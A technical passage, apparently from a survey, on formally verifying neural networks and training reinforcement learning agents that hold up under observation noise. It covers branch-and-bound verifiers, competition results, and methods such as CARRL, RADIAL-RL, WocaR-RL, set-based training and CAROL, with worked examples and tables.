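| Intervals | 4 | 3 times | about 2 times |
| CROWN | 4 | 10 times | about 8 times |

The rule underestimates the benefit for deep networks. On the deep network with two inputs, 100 calculations reduced CROWN's error by a factor of more than 16,000. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons undecided in the early layers, so less error builds up in the later ones.

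For a shallow critic, the rule implies that reducing the error of a linear relaxation 100-fold takes about 100 boxes for 2 uncertain inputs, 10,000 for 4 and 10¹¹ for 11. Processing the boxes one after another, at 1.85 milliseconds each, would take 0.2 seconds, 19 seconds and almost six years, respectively. Splitting the range of each of the Humanoid robot's 376 inputs in half just once would produce about 10¹¹³ boxes.

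Only uncertain inputs count towards d. Splitting worked for the collision-avoidance DQN because noise affected only two of its 11 inputs. A camera image lacks this advantage if every pixel can change.

With many uncertain inputs, verifiers usually split neurons instead, considering each ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. In the critic with x and y, splitting only the first ReLU leaves the bound at 7, because the bound for the active case is still loose. Splitting both gives the exact value of 8. Worst-case computation still grows exponentially, but with the number of undecided neurons rather than the number of inputs.

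### Results from the verification competition

The annual competition shows what branch and bound achieves within a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues report that 8 teams competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

The 2026 edition also included a baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the claim with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. The table compares how many true claims SuperSimple and the winner, α,β-CROWN, each proved. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

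| Benchmark | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 116 seconds | 54 | 139 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds | 0 | 6 |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 21 | 25 |

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and scores five possible advisories. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score, so the networks are similar to a DQN with its sign reversed. Of the benchmark's 186 claims about these networks, 139 are true and 47 are false. Three tools settled all 186, although some had taken days, or never finished, when researchers first tried them. SuperSimple, which makes a single pass of bounds, proved only 39% of the true claims, so most of them needed more than one pass.

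Cersyve is the benchmark closest to a critic because it uses the neural value functions that Yang and colleagues trained for safety. Its claims cover the entire state space rather than a small noise box, so the initial bounds are very loose. SuperSimple found counterexamples to all six false claims but proved none of the six true ones. Branch and bound proved all six true claims.

On the CORA classifiers, by contrast, α,β-CROWN proved only four more claims than SuperSimple and left 28 of 180 undecided. These networks have seven layers of 250 neurons and hundreds or thousands of uncertain inputs, and the time limit was short.

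A small network can also be hard to verify. The LSNC benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, using a network with six inputs and just 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 claims, but no other tool proved any of the 68 true ones.

The organisers also included 60 image-recognition claims chosen for their difficulty. α,β-CROWN had already failed to prove or disprove 18 of them in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, it resolved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

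Software errors can cause a verifier to give a false guarantee, even though a loose bound alone never does. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong verdicts or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on the 3,373 claims in the main track, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that tests verifiers with counterexamples designed to evade the usual searches.

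## Experiments on agents with discrete actions

A loose bound can still help an agent choose well, because the choice depends only on how the actions compare. Researchers have tested this on agents that choose from a short list of actions. Some experiments leave a trained network unchanged and use the bounds to choose each action. Others use the bounds during training so that noise has less effect on the finished network. Both kinds measure the reward the agent collects, so they can show whether bounds on an estimate are useful even when those bounds prove nothing about the return.

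### CARRL: acting on the highest lower bound

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced the CARRL method, and Everett and colleagues later added performance guarantees and further experiments. CARRL takes an ordinary DQN trained on correct observations and changes only how it chooses actions. The agent takes the action with the highest closed-form lower bound on its value, instead of the action with the highest value at the observation.

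Suppose a vehicle can drive straight on or turn:

| Action | Value at the observation | Bounds over the possible true states |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The DQN drives straight on, although this might be worth only 0.1 if the sensor is wrong. CARRL turns, which is worth at least 0.6.

Turning may not be the best action in the true state s₀, but CARRL also limits how much the agent can lose by it:

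max over a of Q(s₀, a) − Q(s₀, chosen action) ≤ highest upper bound − lower bound of the chosen action.

The best action's value cannot exceed the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's value cannot fall below its lower bound. The certificate is the difference between these two bounds, which is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the example. The actual loss may be much smaller, because the two bounds may come from different states.

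The certificate compares critic values. To interpret it in terms of reward, Everett and colleagues assume that the trained network equals the optimal value function. They acknowledge that a real DQN will not converge exactly, and suggest widening every bound by α if the network is known to be within α of the optimal values. This lowers all the lower bounds equally, so the agent's choices stay the same, but the certificate grows by 2α. With α = 0.1, the certificate in the example grows from 0.4 to 0.6. They note that guaranteeing convergence remains a major open problem.

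CARRL's certificate covers one decision at a time. Even a perfect network would not account for later noise, because the optimal values assume correct observations from the next step on. Liang and colleagues object that an action may look safe now and still lead to a state where later noise does great harm.

### Collision avoidance, cartpole and Pong

The vehicle in the collision-avoidance task moves at 1 metre per second and can change its heading by up to 30 degrees to either side. Everett and colleagues tested two disturbances to the other agent's measured position, uniform random noise and an attack that shifts the measurement to push the DQN towards its lowest-valued action. With the plain DQN, collisions rose sharply as either disturbance grew.

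CARRL reduced the collisions, and the reward rose as the assumed noise limit increased to about 0.1, but fell significantly above about 0.2. At a limit of 2.0, the vehicle ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with correct observations. The reward is 0 for running away and −0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues attribute part of this excessive caution to the network, because very cautious actions take the vehicle into states unlike those it was trained on, where the assumption of a perfect value function fails.

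In cartpole, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays upright, to a maximum of 200. A small DQN with two layers of 4 neurons scored 200 with correct observations, 145 under uniform noise of up to 0.5 and 105 under an attack of size 0.075. With an assumed limit of 0.1, CARRL restored the score under attack to 200. The score also fell steeply in this task when the assumed limit was much larger.

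In the Pong experiment, the attack moves the ball down by up to 7 pixels in the image, so the agent positions its paddle too low. CARRL generates an image for every height at which the ball could really be, evaluates the DQN on each, and takes the action whose lowest estimated value is highest. There are so few possible heights that CARRL computes this minimum exactly, without relaxed bounds. The experiment therefore supports the decision rule on a large image network but provides no evidence about how well linear relaxation works there. In 50 games per setting, the reward peaked when the assumed limit on the ball's shift roughly matched the attack.

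The assumed error limit is easy to match to the disturbance in an experiment, but this is hard in use because the size of the disturbance may be unknown. For uniform noise in cartpole and collision avoidance, the limit that gave the most reward was smaller than the largest possible error. If an agent were tuned for average reward under such random noise, its certificate would no longer hold, because some errors would exceed the assumed limit.

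The tighter linear-programming bounds rarely changed the vehicle's actions under moderate noise and made little difference to its reward. With them, the agent did slightly better when the assumed noise limit was too large and slightly worse when it was too small. Looser bounds made the agent a little more cautious, which helped when it had underestimated the noise. CARRL's bounds were still less conservative than a common rule of thumb, which enlarges the other agent's radius to cover the uncertain region. In the plotted examples, that rule gave every action a lower value than CARRL's bounds did.

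Another test used a second agent that deliberately steered towards the vehicle. CARRL has no model of hostile behaviour, but treating the other agent's position as uncertain made the vehicle keep its distance, and collisions fell. The reward improved less than it had under noisy observations.

### Training with bounds: SA-DQN and RADIAL-RL

CARRL has to compute bounds at every decision, and they may be loose because ordinary training does not keep them tight. Training with bounds addresses both problems, since the finished agent can act like an ordinary DQN.

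SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is computed at the allowed observation where another action's value most exceeds that of the agent's original choice, or comes closest to it if none exceeds it. Training raises the original action's value relative to the other's until it leads by a set margin, beyond which the penalty is constant. This is meant to keep the action the same under noise, whether or not a different action would reduce the return.

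RADIAL-RL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, takes that cost into account. Let a be the action taken and y an alternative. The penalty for y is the product of two numbers:

- The difference D = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)), which is what the agent would lose by switching.
- The overlap max(0, upper bound of y − lower bound of a + D/2).

The three-action DQN from the earlier reachable-action test shows how the penalty works. The agent takes B, which has a value of 6 and a range of 5 to 7. For A, with a value of 5 and a range of 4 to 6, the difference is 1 and the overlap is 6 − 5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the penalty is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. For C, with a value of 2 and a range of 1 to 3, the difference is 4 and the overlap is 3 − 5 + 2 = 0, so there is no penalty. If C's upper bound rose to 4, the penalty would be 4 × 1 = 4 even though noise still could not make the agent choose C, so training would respond to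 this dangerous action before it became possible.

A weight κ balances the ordinary loss against the penalty. The bounds come from interval bound propagation.

These ranges cover only part of the critic's output under noise. The network that Oikarinen and colleagues use splits each action's value into a state value, shared by all actions, and an advantage specific to that action. RADIAL bounds only the advantages and keeps the state value at its noise-free level. The ranges are enough to check whether noise can change the agent's choice, because the state value cancels when the agent compares actions. To compare the critic's lowest output with a reward threshold, a user would have to bound both parts.

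### WocaR-RL: a second critic for the worst case

SA-DQN and RADIAL-RL consider one decision at a time. WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues, trains a second critic to estimate what the agent will earn if noise works against it at every later step. Its target comes from the worst-attack Bellman operator:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

A(s′) is the set of actions that the agent could take after an allowed error in observing the next state s′. Liang and colleagues proved that the operator has a single fixed point, which is the policy's worst-case value. The proof is similar to Zhang and colleagues' uniqueness proof for state values, and uses the fact that the minima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions.

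Computing A(s′) exactly is hard, so WocaR-RL uses bounds on the network's outputs to find a larger set that is certain to contain it. Adding actions cannot raise the minimum, so each application of the operator gives a result no higher than the exact one, and the fixed point is no higher either. In theory, any error from loose bounds therefore makes the estimate too low.

This guarantee does not cover the trained critic, because its estimates can end up above the fixed point in some states. Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with rewards under a strong attack in two simulated walking tasks. The estimates and rewards followed the same trend during training, but reward normalisation had put them on different scales, so the comparison could not show whether the estimates stayed below the rewards.

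WocaR-RL uses the second critic to steer the agent towards actions with a high worst-case value. It also penalises changes in the agent's output under noise, and weights this penalty by the difference between the best and worst action values in each state. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle, because a wrong move then loses the point.

### Scores with and without attack

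Oikarinen and colleagues compared agents on four Atari video games. SA-DQN and RADIAL were trained to withstand errors of up to 1/255 of each pixel's range. On every frame, the attack takes ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to try to change the agent's action. The table gives average scores over 20 runs. Its last two columns, the greedy worst-case reward and the share of decisions certified, assume errors of up to 1/255.

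| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case | Decisions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
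| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −20.9 | −21 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

Training with bounds greatly improved scores under this attack and reduced them only slightly without it. Without the attack, SA-DQN scored about a tenth lower than the plain DQN in Freeway, and RADIAL stayed close to the plain DQN in every game. Results varied when the noise exceeded the limit used in training. At 5/255, SA-DQN lost nearly every point in Pong, while RADIAL won every point.

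PGD is a fairly weak test, however. It tries to change the action without asking which replacement would do the most harm, and some changes even help the agent. RADIAL scored slightly more in Freeway under attack than without it. Liang and colleagues therefore added PA-AD, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to minimise the agent's reward. These are their results for errors of up to 3/255:

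| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| | WocaR | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| | RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| | WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

In BankHeist, PGD barely lowered RADIAL's score, but PA-AD cut it by more than half. WocaR did best of the four, which supports looking beyond a single decision, but it still lost 38%. On the same hardware, training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR, so the second critic added little training time.

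Oikarinen and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games, which generate new levels automatically, and tested them on the full range of levels, including ones the agents had not seen. These agents have a separate policy network, and RADIAL bounds its action probabilities instead of a critic's values. In Fruitbot, when PGD could change each pixel by 5/255, an ordinary agent's average score fell from 26.1 to 8.5, while the RADIAL agent's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. RADIAL's disadvantage appeared on the training levels, where its agent scored 6.6 in Jumper without attack, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary agent.

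### Certified decisions and the greedy worst case

A decision counts as certified if the bounds prove that no allowed noise changes the agent's action. If every decision in an episode is certified and the game is deterministic, allowed noise cannot alter the episode, so the agent's return is the same as it would be without noise. This guarantee holds even if the critic's values are very inaccurate, because the critic only has to rank the actions consistently. SA-DQN reached a certification rate of 100% in Pong and Freeway.

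The guarantee disappears quickly when the rate of certified decisions falls below 100%, because one changed action can lead to states that the original episode never visited, where the agent may be much easier to mislead. The rate also doesn't distinguish harmless changes of action from disastrous ones. In Pong, RADIAL had fewer certified decisions than SA-DQN but withstood much larger errors.

The greedy worst-case reward, which follows the lowest-rated possible action at each step, is meant to measure the consequences of the uncertified decisions. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this shortcut on a short Freeway task, reaching the first reward within 80 frames, where they could search every possible action sequence. The greedy result agreed with the full search in every episode at three noise limits. At two others, it agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the remaining three.

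This is encouraging, but a short task with one reward is weak evidence about a long game. The proxy can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no error could cause. An ordinary agent trained with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong under PGD at 1/255, yet its greedy worst case was −21 and none of its decisions were certified. These numbers don't show whether a better attack would defeat the agent or the bounds were too loose.

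RADIAL's greedy worst case in RoadRunner, 45,770, is higher than its average without attack, 44,495. A true worst case can't be higher than the noise-free result, because zero error is one of the options, so the greedy measure is an estimate. The difference is within the variation between runs.

### When the worst case becomes too pessimistic

CARRL's runaway vehicle shows the effect of excessive caution on a single decision. In a worst-case critic, the same problem can build up over time. Consider an environment with one state and γ = 0.9, where action A earns 1, B earns 0.9 and C earns 0. If noise can make the agent take A or B, the worst-case value of taking A now is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If loose bounds also include C as a possible action, the estimate drops to 1 because it is calculated with C at every later step, although the agent never takes C.

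A larger ε widens the score ranges, so more actions stay on the list. Once every action is on it, the worst-attack operator gives the value of always acting as badly as possible after the first step. That value is the same for every policy, so training can no longer use it to distinguish more robust policies from less robust ones.

Softer operators avoid this by considering how likely each error is. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, replace the minimum over observations with

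−α log E[exp(−V/α)],

where the expected value is over an assumed noise distribution. A small α gives nearly the minimum and a large one nearly the average. Suppose V is 10 for 99% of errors and 0 for the other 1%. The minimum is 0 and the average 9.9, while the formula gives 4.6 for α = 1 and 9.7 for α = 5. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* instead adds κ times the worst value to 1 − κ times the average, which gives 7.9 in this example for κ = 0.2. Both operators still converge to a single value function. But that function can be higher than the worst-case return, so even an exact solution would not be a lower bound on it.

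### Later findings

The Atari scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reported top-tier results on several benchmarks with an agent called CAR-DQN, and questioned the supposed conflict between performance and robustness. The paper assumes that small observation errors do not change which action is optimal, and proves from this that a single deterministic policy is best both under attack and without noise. The assumption rules out cases like Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where any state can look like any other.

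If the best policy is already robust, a DQN's weakness must come from imperfect learning. The paper attributes this weakness to training that keeps the average one-step error small but allows large errors in a few states, which an attacker can exploit. CAR-DQN is designed to reduce the largest error instead, much as the correction δ in the reward proof must cover the worst state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) explains that nobody can compute this maximum exactly when the environment's dynamics are unknown and its states are continuous. The method therefore minimises a substitute computed from batches of recorded transitions.

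Interval bounds have also been used outside games, in the anti-jamming radio of Zhao and colleagues, where separate networks choose the frequency, power and modulation. Training compresses each action's range of values towards its centre and penalises any overlap with the best action's range. The robust agent's throughput was 2.38% lower than that of an agent trained and tested on perfect measurements. When measurement errors stayed within the assumed limit of 10 watts, about 83.3% of the robust agent's decisions matched those the standard agent makes without noise. At 20 watts, 42.2% of the standard agent's decisions matched those it makes without noise. The robust agent also became less reliable beyond its assumed limit, but it declined the least of the agents tested.

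These tests used random errors, so they don't establish the worst case. The interval formulas in the paper's appendix are also wrong for negative weights, because they multiply lower limits by the weights to get lower limits. For example, an input between 0 and 1 with a weight of −1 gets a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of −1. If the software uses the same formulas, its ranges are not sound bounds. The discount factor is only 0.3, so a reward three steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its size, and the task provides little evidence about noise that builds up over a long episode.

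Andam and colleagues re-examined the training methods in 2026 on simulated robots with continuous actions. They tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, far more than earlier studies had used. WocaR-RL's worst-case objective did badly on its own but improved greatly with a penalty of the kind SA-DQN's authors introduced for continuous control, which limits how much noise can change the policy:

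| Robot | Worst-case objective, no attack | Worst-case objective, under attack | With the added penalty, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 | −89 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,317 | 596 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 | 185 | 4,444 |

Each score under attack is the agent's lowest across three families of attack. Liang and colleagues' full method also penalizes changes in the policy, so the poor results apply only to the worst-case objective without this penalty. Andam and colleagues explain these results with a new bound on the return lost to noise. The bound is the sum of a term that the worst-case objective reduces and a term that grows with the change in the policy's action probabilities. Training on the objective alone does not control the second term.

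They also found that a stricter robustness target can lower an agent's score under attack. One of their methods limits the estimated loss under attack to a chosen fraction of the agent's return. When they tightened this limit from 20% to 10%, the agent's score on HalfCheetah under one family of attacks fell from 4,680 to 888.

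## Experiments that pass whole sets through actor and critic

Motor torques vary continuously, so observation noise can lead a robot to any action in a whole region rather than one from a short list. Many training methods search for one especially harmful observation and train on it. Wendl and colleagues instead pass the whole set of allowed observations through the actor, and in one version also through the critic, and train the networks to keep the resulting sets small. They published the current version of the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

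### From an observation set to a training loss

The method modifies DDPG. At each time step, with the environment in state s, the program does the following:

1. It forms the observation zonotope S = ⟨s, εI⟩, a box with centre s that extends ε in every direction.
2. It passes S through the actor, using the zonotope rules for linear layers and activations, to get a set A that contains every action the noise could cause.
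3. It shifts A by a random exploration step and executes the action at the centre.
4. It stores the state, the action set, the reward and the next state for later training.

To train the critic, the program passes S and A through it together and obtains an interval with centre c and width d. The loss is

½(c − y)² + (η_Q/ε) ln d,

where y is the training target and η_Q sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls the centre towards the target, and the second narrows the interval. With the paper's settings, η_Q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, halving the width always lowers the loss by about 0.07, whether the width falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

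The critic still trains on DDPG's target, computed for one next state and one action, so it learns roughly the return an agent with perfect sensors would get.

The match with perfect sensors is only rough because the centre of A can differ from the noise-free action. For example, if a pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, the zonotope's centre after the ReLU is 0.25, although ReLU(0) = 0. Wendl and colleagues prove that this centre equals the neuron's average output when the pre-activation is spread evenly over its interval, so the executed action resembles an average over the noise.

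The actor's training raises the critic's value at the centre and subtracts a penalty:

(η_μ/ε) × [ω × (sum of ln width over the actions) + (1 − ω) × ln d].

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the actor's output and the critic's. With ω = 1, the penalty does not include the critic's interval, so the program can skip computing it. Wendl and colleagues call this version SA-PC, for set-based actor and point-based critic. SA-SC passes sets through both networks. In the comparison of weights, SA-SC refers to ω = 0, where the penalty includes only the critic's interval.

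The two penalties can change an actor in different ways. Suppose a robot has two motors, noise can shift each torque independently by up to 1, and the critic's value changes by 9 per unit of the first torque and 1 per unit of the second. Narrowing the first torque's range by 1% shrinks the critic's interval by 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for the second. A penalty on the critic's interval therefore mainly narrows the first torque's range. A penalty on the actions gives both torques equal weight, so it also narrows the range of the second, which hardly affects the value.

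### Which noise the critic's interval covers

As noted for the general query, the critic's interval encloses Q(x, μ(x)), the value without observation noise. For the actor that copies its observation and the gentle critic, that value is 10 everywhere, so the interval has zero width. With ω = 0, the penalty therefore has no effect on training, even though an observation error of 1 can lower the value to 9. With ω = 1, the penalty still acts on the actions, which vary by 1 in each direction.

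Giving the critic the single state s and the set A would cover the observation noise instead. The mismatch affects only what the critic's interval measures during training, because the final guarantee comes from a separate calculation that applies the noise to the observations.

### A guaranteed return from reachable states

After training, the toolbox CORA computes sets that contain every state the system could reach from a given state, with new observation noise at each step. CORA's documentation, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, calls this closed-loop verification because the calculation includes the physical system that the network controls. Bounding a critic's output is open-loop verification, which analyzes only the network.

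The rewards in the experiments are known functions of the state. In most of the tasks, the reward is minus a weighted distance from a goal s*, with weights w. If S_t contains every state that is reachable at step t, the return is at least

−Σ γᵗ × (max over s in S_t of w·|s − s*|).

This formula does not use the critic. Suppose a robot moves along a line towards 0, with a weight of 1 and γ = 0.99. It starts at exactly 4, can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 after one step, and anywhere from −0.5 to 1 after two. Its greatest possible distances from 0 are 4, 2.5 and 1, so the return over these three times is at least −(4 + 2.475 + 0.98), or about −7.46. This proves that the return stays above a reward threshold of −8. The bound may be pessimistic because the greatest distances at different times may come from different trajectories.

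Wendl and colleagues also give a shortcut for the maximum, which adds the weighted distance of the set's centre from the goal to half the width of the set of weighted sums w·s. The shortcut is correct when all the states lie on the same side of the goal in every weighted coordinate, but otherwise it can be too small. For example, suppose the states are (β, −β) with β between −1 and 1, the goal is (0, 0) and both weights are 1. The maximum distance is 2, reached at (1, −1), but the shortcut gives 0 because the coordinates always add up to 0. Adding the half-widths of the two coordinates separately gives the correct 2. If the software uses the shortcut, some guaranteed returns may be slightly too high. This could hardly matter in the tasks with two state variables, because the speed has a weight of only 0.01.

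This calculation has much the same requirements as the robust Bellman inequality, except that it does not need a region the agent can never leave, because it computes where the agent could be over a fixed time.

### Results on four control tasks

| Task | State variables | Aim | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 2 | hover at a set height | 3 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | balance upright | 3 seconds |
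| Navigation | 4 | reach a goal without hitting an obstacle | 8 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | hover at a set point | 3 seconds |

Each actor and critic has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 ReLU neurons. Wendl and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds and a noise limit of 0.1, and compared SA-PC and SA-SC with standard DDPG and with methods that train on individual attacks.

The set-based agents could be verified at noise limits up to 9 times larger than those for the other agents. Their guaranteed returns also fell more slowly as the noise increased. On the 1D quadrotor, the SA-PC agent's reachable set stayed small even at ε = 0.15, which is above the limit used in training.

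SA-PC did best at large ε and worse at small ε. Its quadrotor flew more slowly and reached the goal later because the actor reacted weakly to everything it observed. Agents trained with intermediate values of ω recovered the guaranteed return at small ε and were still much more robust than those from standard training at large ε. Raising η_μ, the overall strength of the actor's penalty, had a similar effect to choosing SA-PC. It slightly lowered the guaranteed return near zero noise and raised it at large noise. Very large values of η_μ slowed training or kept it from converging.

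A higher guaranteed return can come from a better worst case or from a tighter analysis, and the lower bound alone does not show which. Agents trained on two kinds of attack did better than the standard agent under those same attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no better. Wendl and colleagues take this as a sign that such agents withstand only the attacks they trained on. Some of them may instead be robust in ways the analysis is too loose to prove.

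Set-based training certainly makes the analysis easier. The table gives the time each of four toolboxes took to verify agents for the navigation task.

| Toolbox | Standard agent | Set-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.5 seconds |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 seconds |

CORA had the largest speed-up, more than 200 times, which is unsurprising because training penalised the same kind of zonotope that CORA computes. The set-based agent was also easier to verify with the other three toolboxes, which work differently, so the benefit does not depend on matching the verifier to the training.

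The extra cost of training is modest for SA-PC and larger for SA-SC. These are seconds per ten training epochs:

| Task | Standard | Trained on attacks | SA-PC | SA-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 1.58 | 1.98–2.10 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.82 | 2.02–2.04 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 2.35 | 2.84–2.89 | 4.35 | 12.43 |

SA-SC is slow because the critic's input includes every generator that the actor's relaxations added, and the critic adds more. The program also has to store these large action sets. SA-PC avoids the critic's share of this work and achieves the best guarantees under strong noise, so the main argument for passing sets through the critic is performance under weak noise.

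### How a critic's range can shrink without making the agent safer

A narrow critic range does not necessarily mean that the agent is safe. Training can narrow the range by changing the actor, which changes what the agent does, or by changing the critic, which changes only the estimate.

In the earlier example, the actor copies its observation, the state is known, and observation errors are at most 1. If the gentle critic, 10 − |s − a|, is accurate, the value ranges from 9 to 10, so the claim that it is always at least 9.5 is false. With a flatter critic, 10 − 0.1|s − a|, the range shrinks to 9.9 to 10 and a verifier can prove the claim, although the agent takes the same actions and earns the same rewards. The lower bound is higher because the flatter critic overestimates the worst actions. The one-step check from the reward proof could detect that overestimate, but the range alone cannot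 reveal it.

The set-based loss favours this kind of flattening. Consider a critic with a single weight, Q = θx, and targets that equal x at the states 1 and −1. The accurate slope is θ = 1. With ε = 0.1, the interval has width 0.2θ, and the average loss is

½(θ − 1)² + (η_Q/0.1) ln(0.2θ).

With η_Q = 0.01, gradient descent from the accurate slope settles at θ ≈ 0.89, so the interval is about 11% too narrow. With η_Q = 1, the loss keeps falling as θ shrinks towards 0, and the critic becomes flat. A flat critic also has the lowest loss with η_Q = 0.01, because ln d has no lower limit, but this weaker penalty leaves a stable point near the accurate slope where training can stop.

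Wendl and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied η_Q for SA-SC. At η_Q = 1, they describe the value function as "highly contractive". Training had trouble converging, and the guaranteed return was lower at small ε. A likely reason is that the actor learns from the critic's slope, so a nearly flat critic gives it little information about which action is better. As η_Q decreased, the critic reflected more of the variation caused by noise, the actor became more cautious, and the guaranteed return at large ε rose. The best setting was 0.01, and smaller values gave worse results.

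Penalising the critic's range helped to some extent, but the strongest penalty did not give the safest agent. SA-PC, which does not penalise the range, had the best guarantees at large ε. These comparisons use guaranteed returns under different penalties rather than measured critic ranges, so they don't show how closely the range is related to the guaranteed return. They are still a good reason not to use the range as a safety score, especially when training has penalised it directly.

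### CAROL: learning the missing model

Reachability analysis needs equations for the environment, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that learns a model of the environment and analyses that instead. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets that contain all its possible values, and interval bound propagation is one example.

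From a known starting state, CAROL repeats four operations:

1. Widen the box of possible true states by the noise limit, to get a box of possible observations.
2. Pass the observations through the policy to get a box of actions.
3. Pass the true states and the actions through the learned model, and widen the predicted states and rewards by the model's error.
4. Add the rewards to the running total.

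This separates the true state from the observation, so the result covers observation noise. It also bounds the sum of the rewards without a critic.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri illustrate the calculation with an agent that starts in state s = 1, takes an action a equal to its observation, and receives a reward of s + a. The next state is s + a plus random noise with mean 0. With correct observations, the expected rewards are 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If each observation can be off by 0.5, the first reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and so does the average next state. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, which gives a second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected total is therefore at least 4, and this bound is exact because an adversary can reach it by lowering both observations by 0.5.

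Boxes work much less well for an agent that corrects its own deviations. With the policy changed to a = −o and the random noise left out, the next state is s − (s + e) = −e, which is never more than 0.5 from zero. But separate boxes for state and action don't record how the action depends on the state. If the state box extends to R from zero, the action box extends to R + 0.5 and the next state box to 2R + 0.5. Starting from a state known to be 0, the state box extends to 511.5 after ten steps.

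CAROL uses plain intervals for training and the tighter CROWN bounds for the final certificate, but errors still accumulate. Training considers just one step at a time, penalising the gap between the predicted reward and its lowest possible value. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri tested CAROL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. They trained the agents with noise limits of 0.05 or 0.075 and certified them at only 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at this lower limit, CAROL could not give a good certified reward for the four-legged Ant once the horizon reached 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah at 20. At short horizons, it certified higher rewards than the methods it was compared with.

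The certificate is probabilistic because it relies on a learned model. To estimate the model's error, the researchers ran random policies and chose a limit that covers 90% of the errors. If that rate applied independently at every step, all ten predictions in a ten-step run would stay within the limit only about 35% of the time. The paper's main theorem therefore subtracts (1 − 0.9ᵀ) × C for a horizon of T steps, where C reflects how quickly errors grow, and makes a second subtraction for the limited number of sampled runs. With 25 starting states, 95% confidence requires subtracting about 0.9 standard deviations. The plotted certified rewards are the averages before either subtraction, so they are weaker evidence than a complete guarantee.

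The printed formula for C also appears to give too small a value. In the formula, an error in the state grows by a factor of L_E·L_π per step, where L_E and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. This omits the direct effect of the current state on the next one. For example, a policy that always takes the same action has L_π = 0, which makes the factor zero, but an environment that doubles the state would still double the error. The factor should be L_E(1 + L_π), in line with the constant that Badings and colleagues use.

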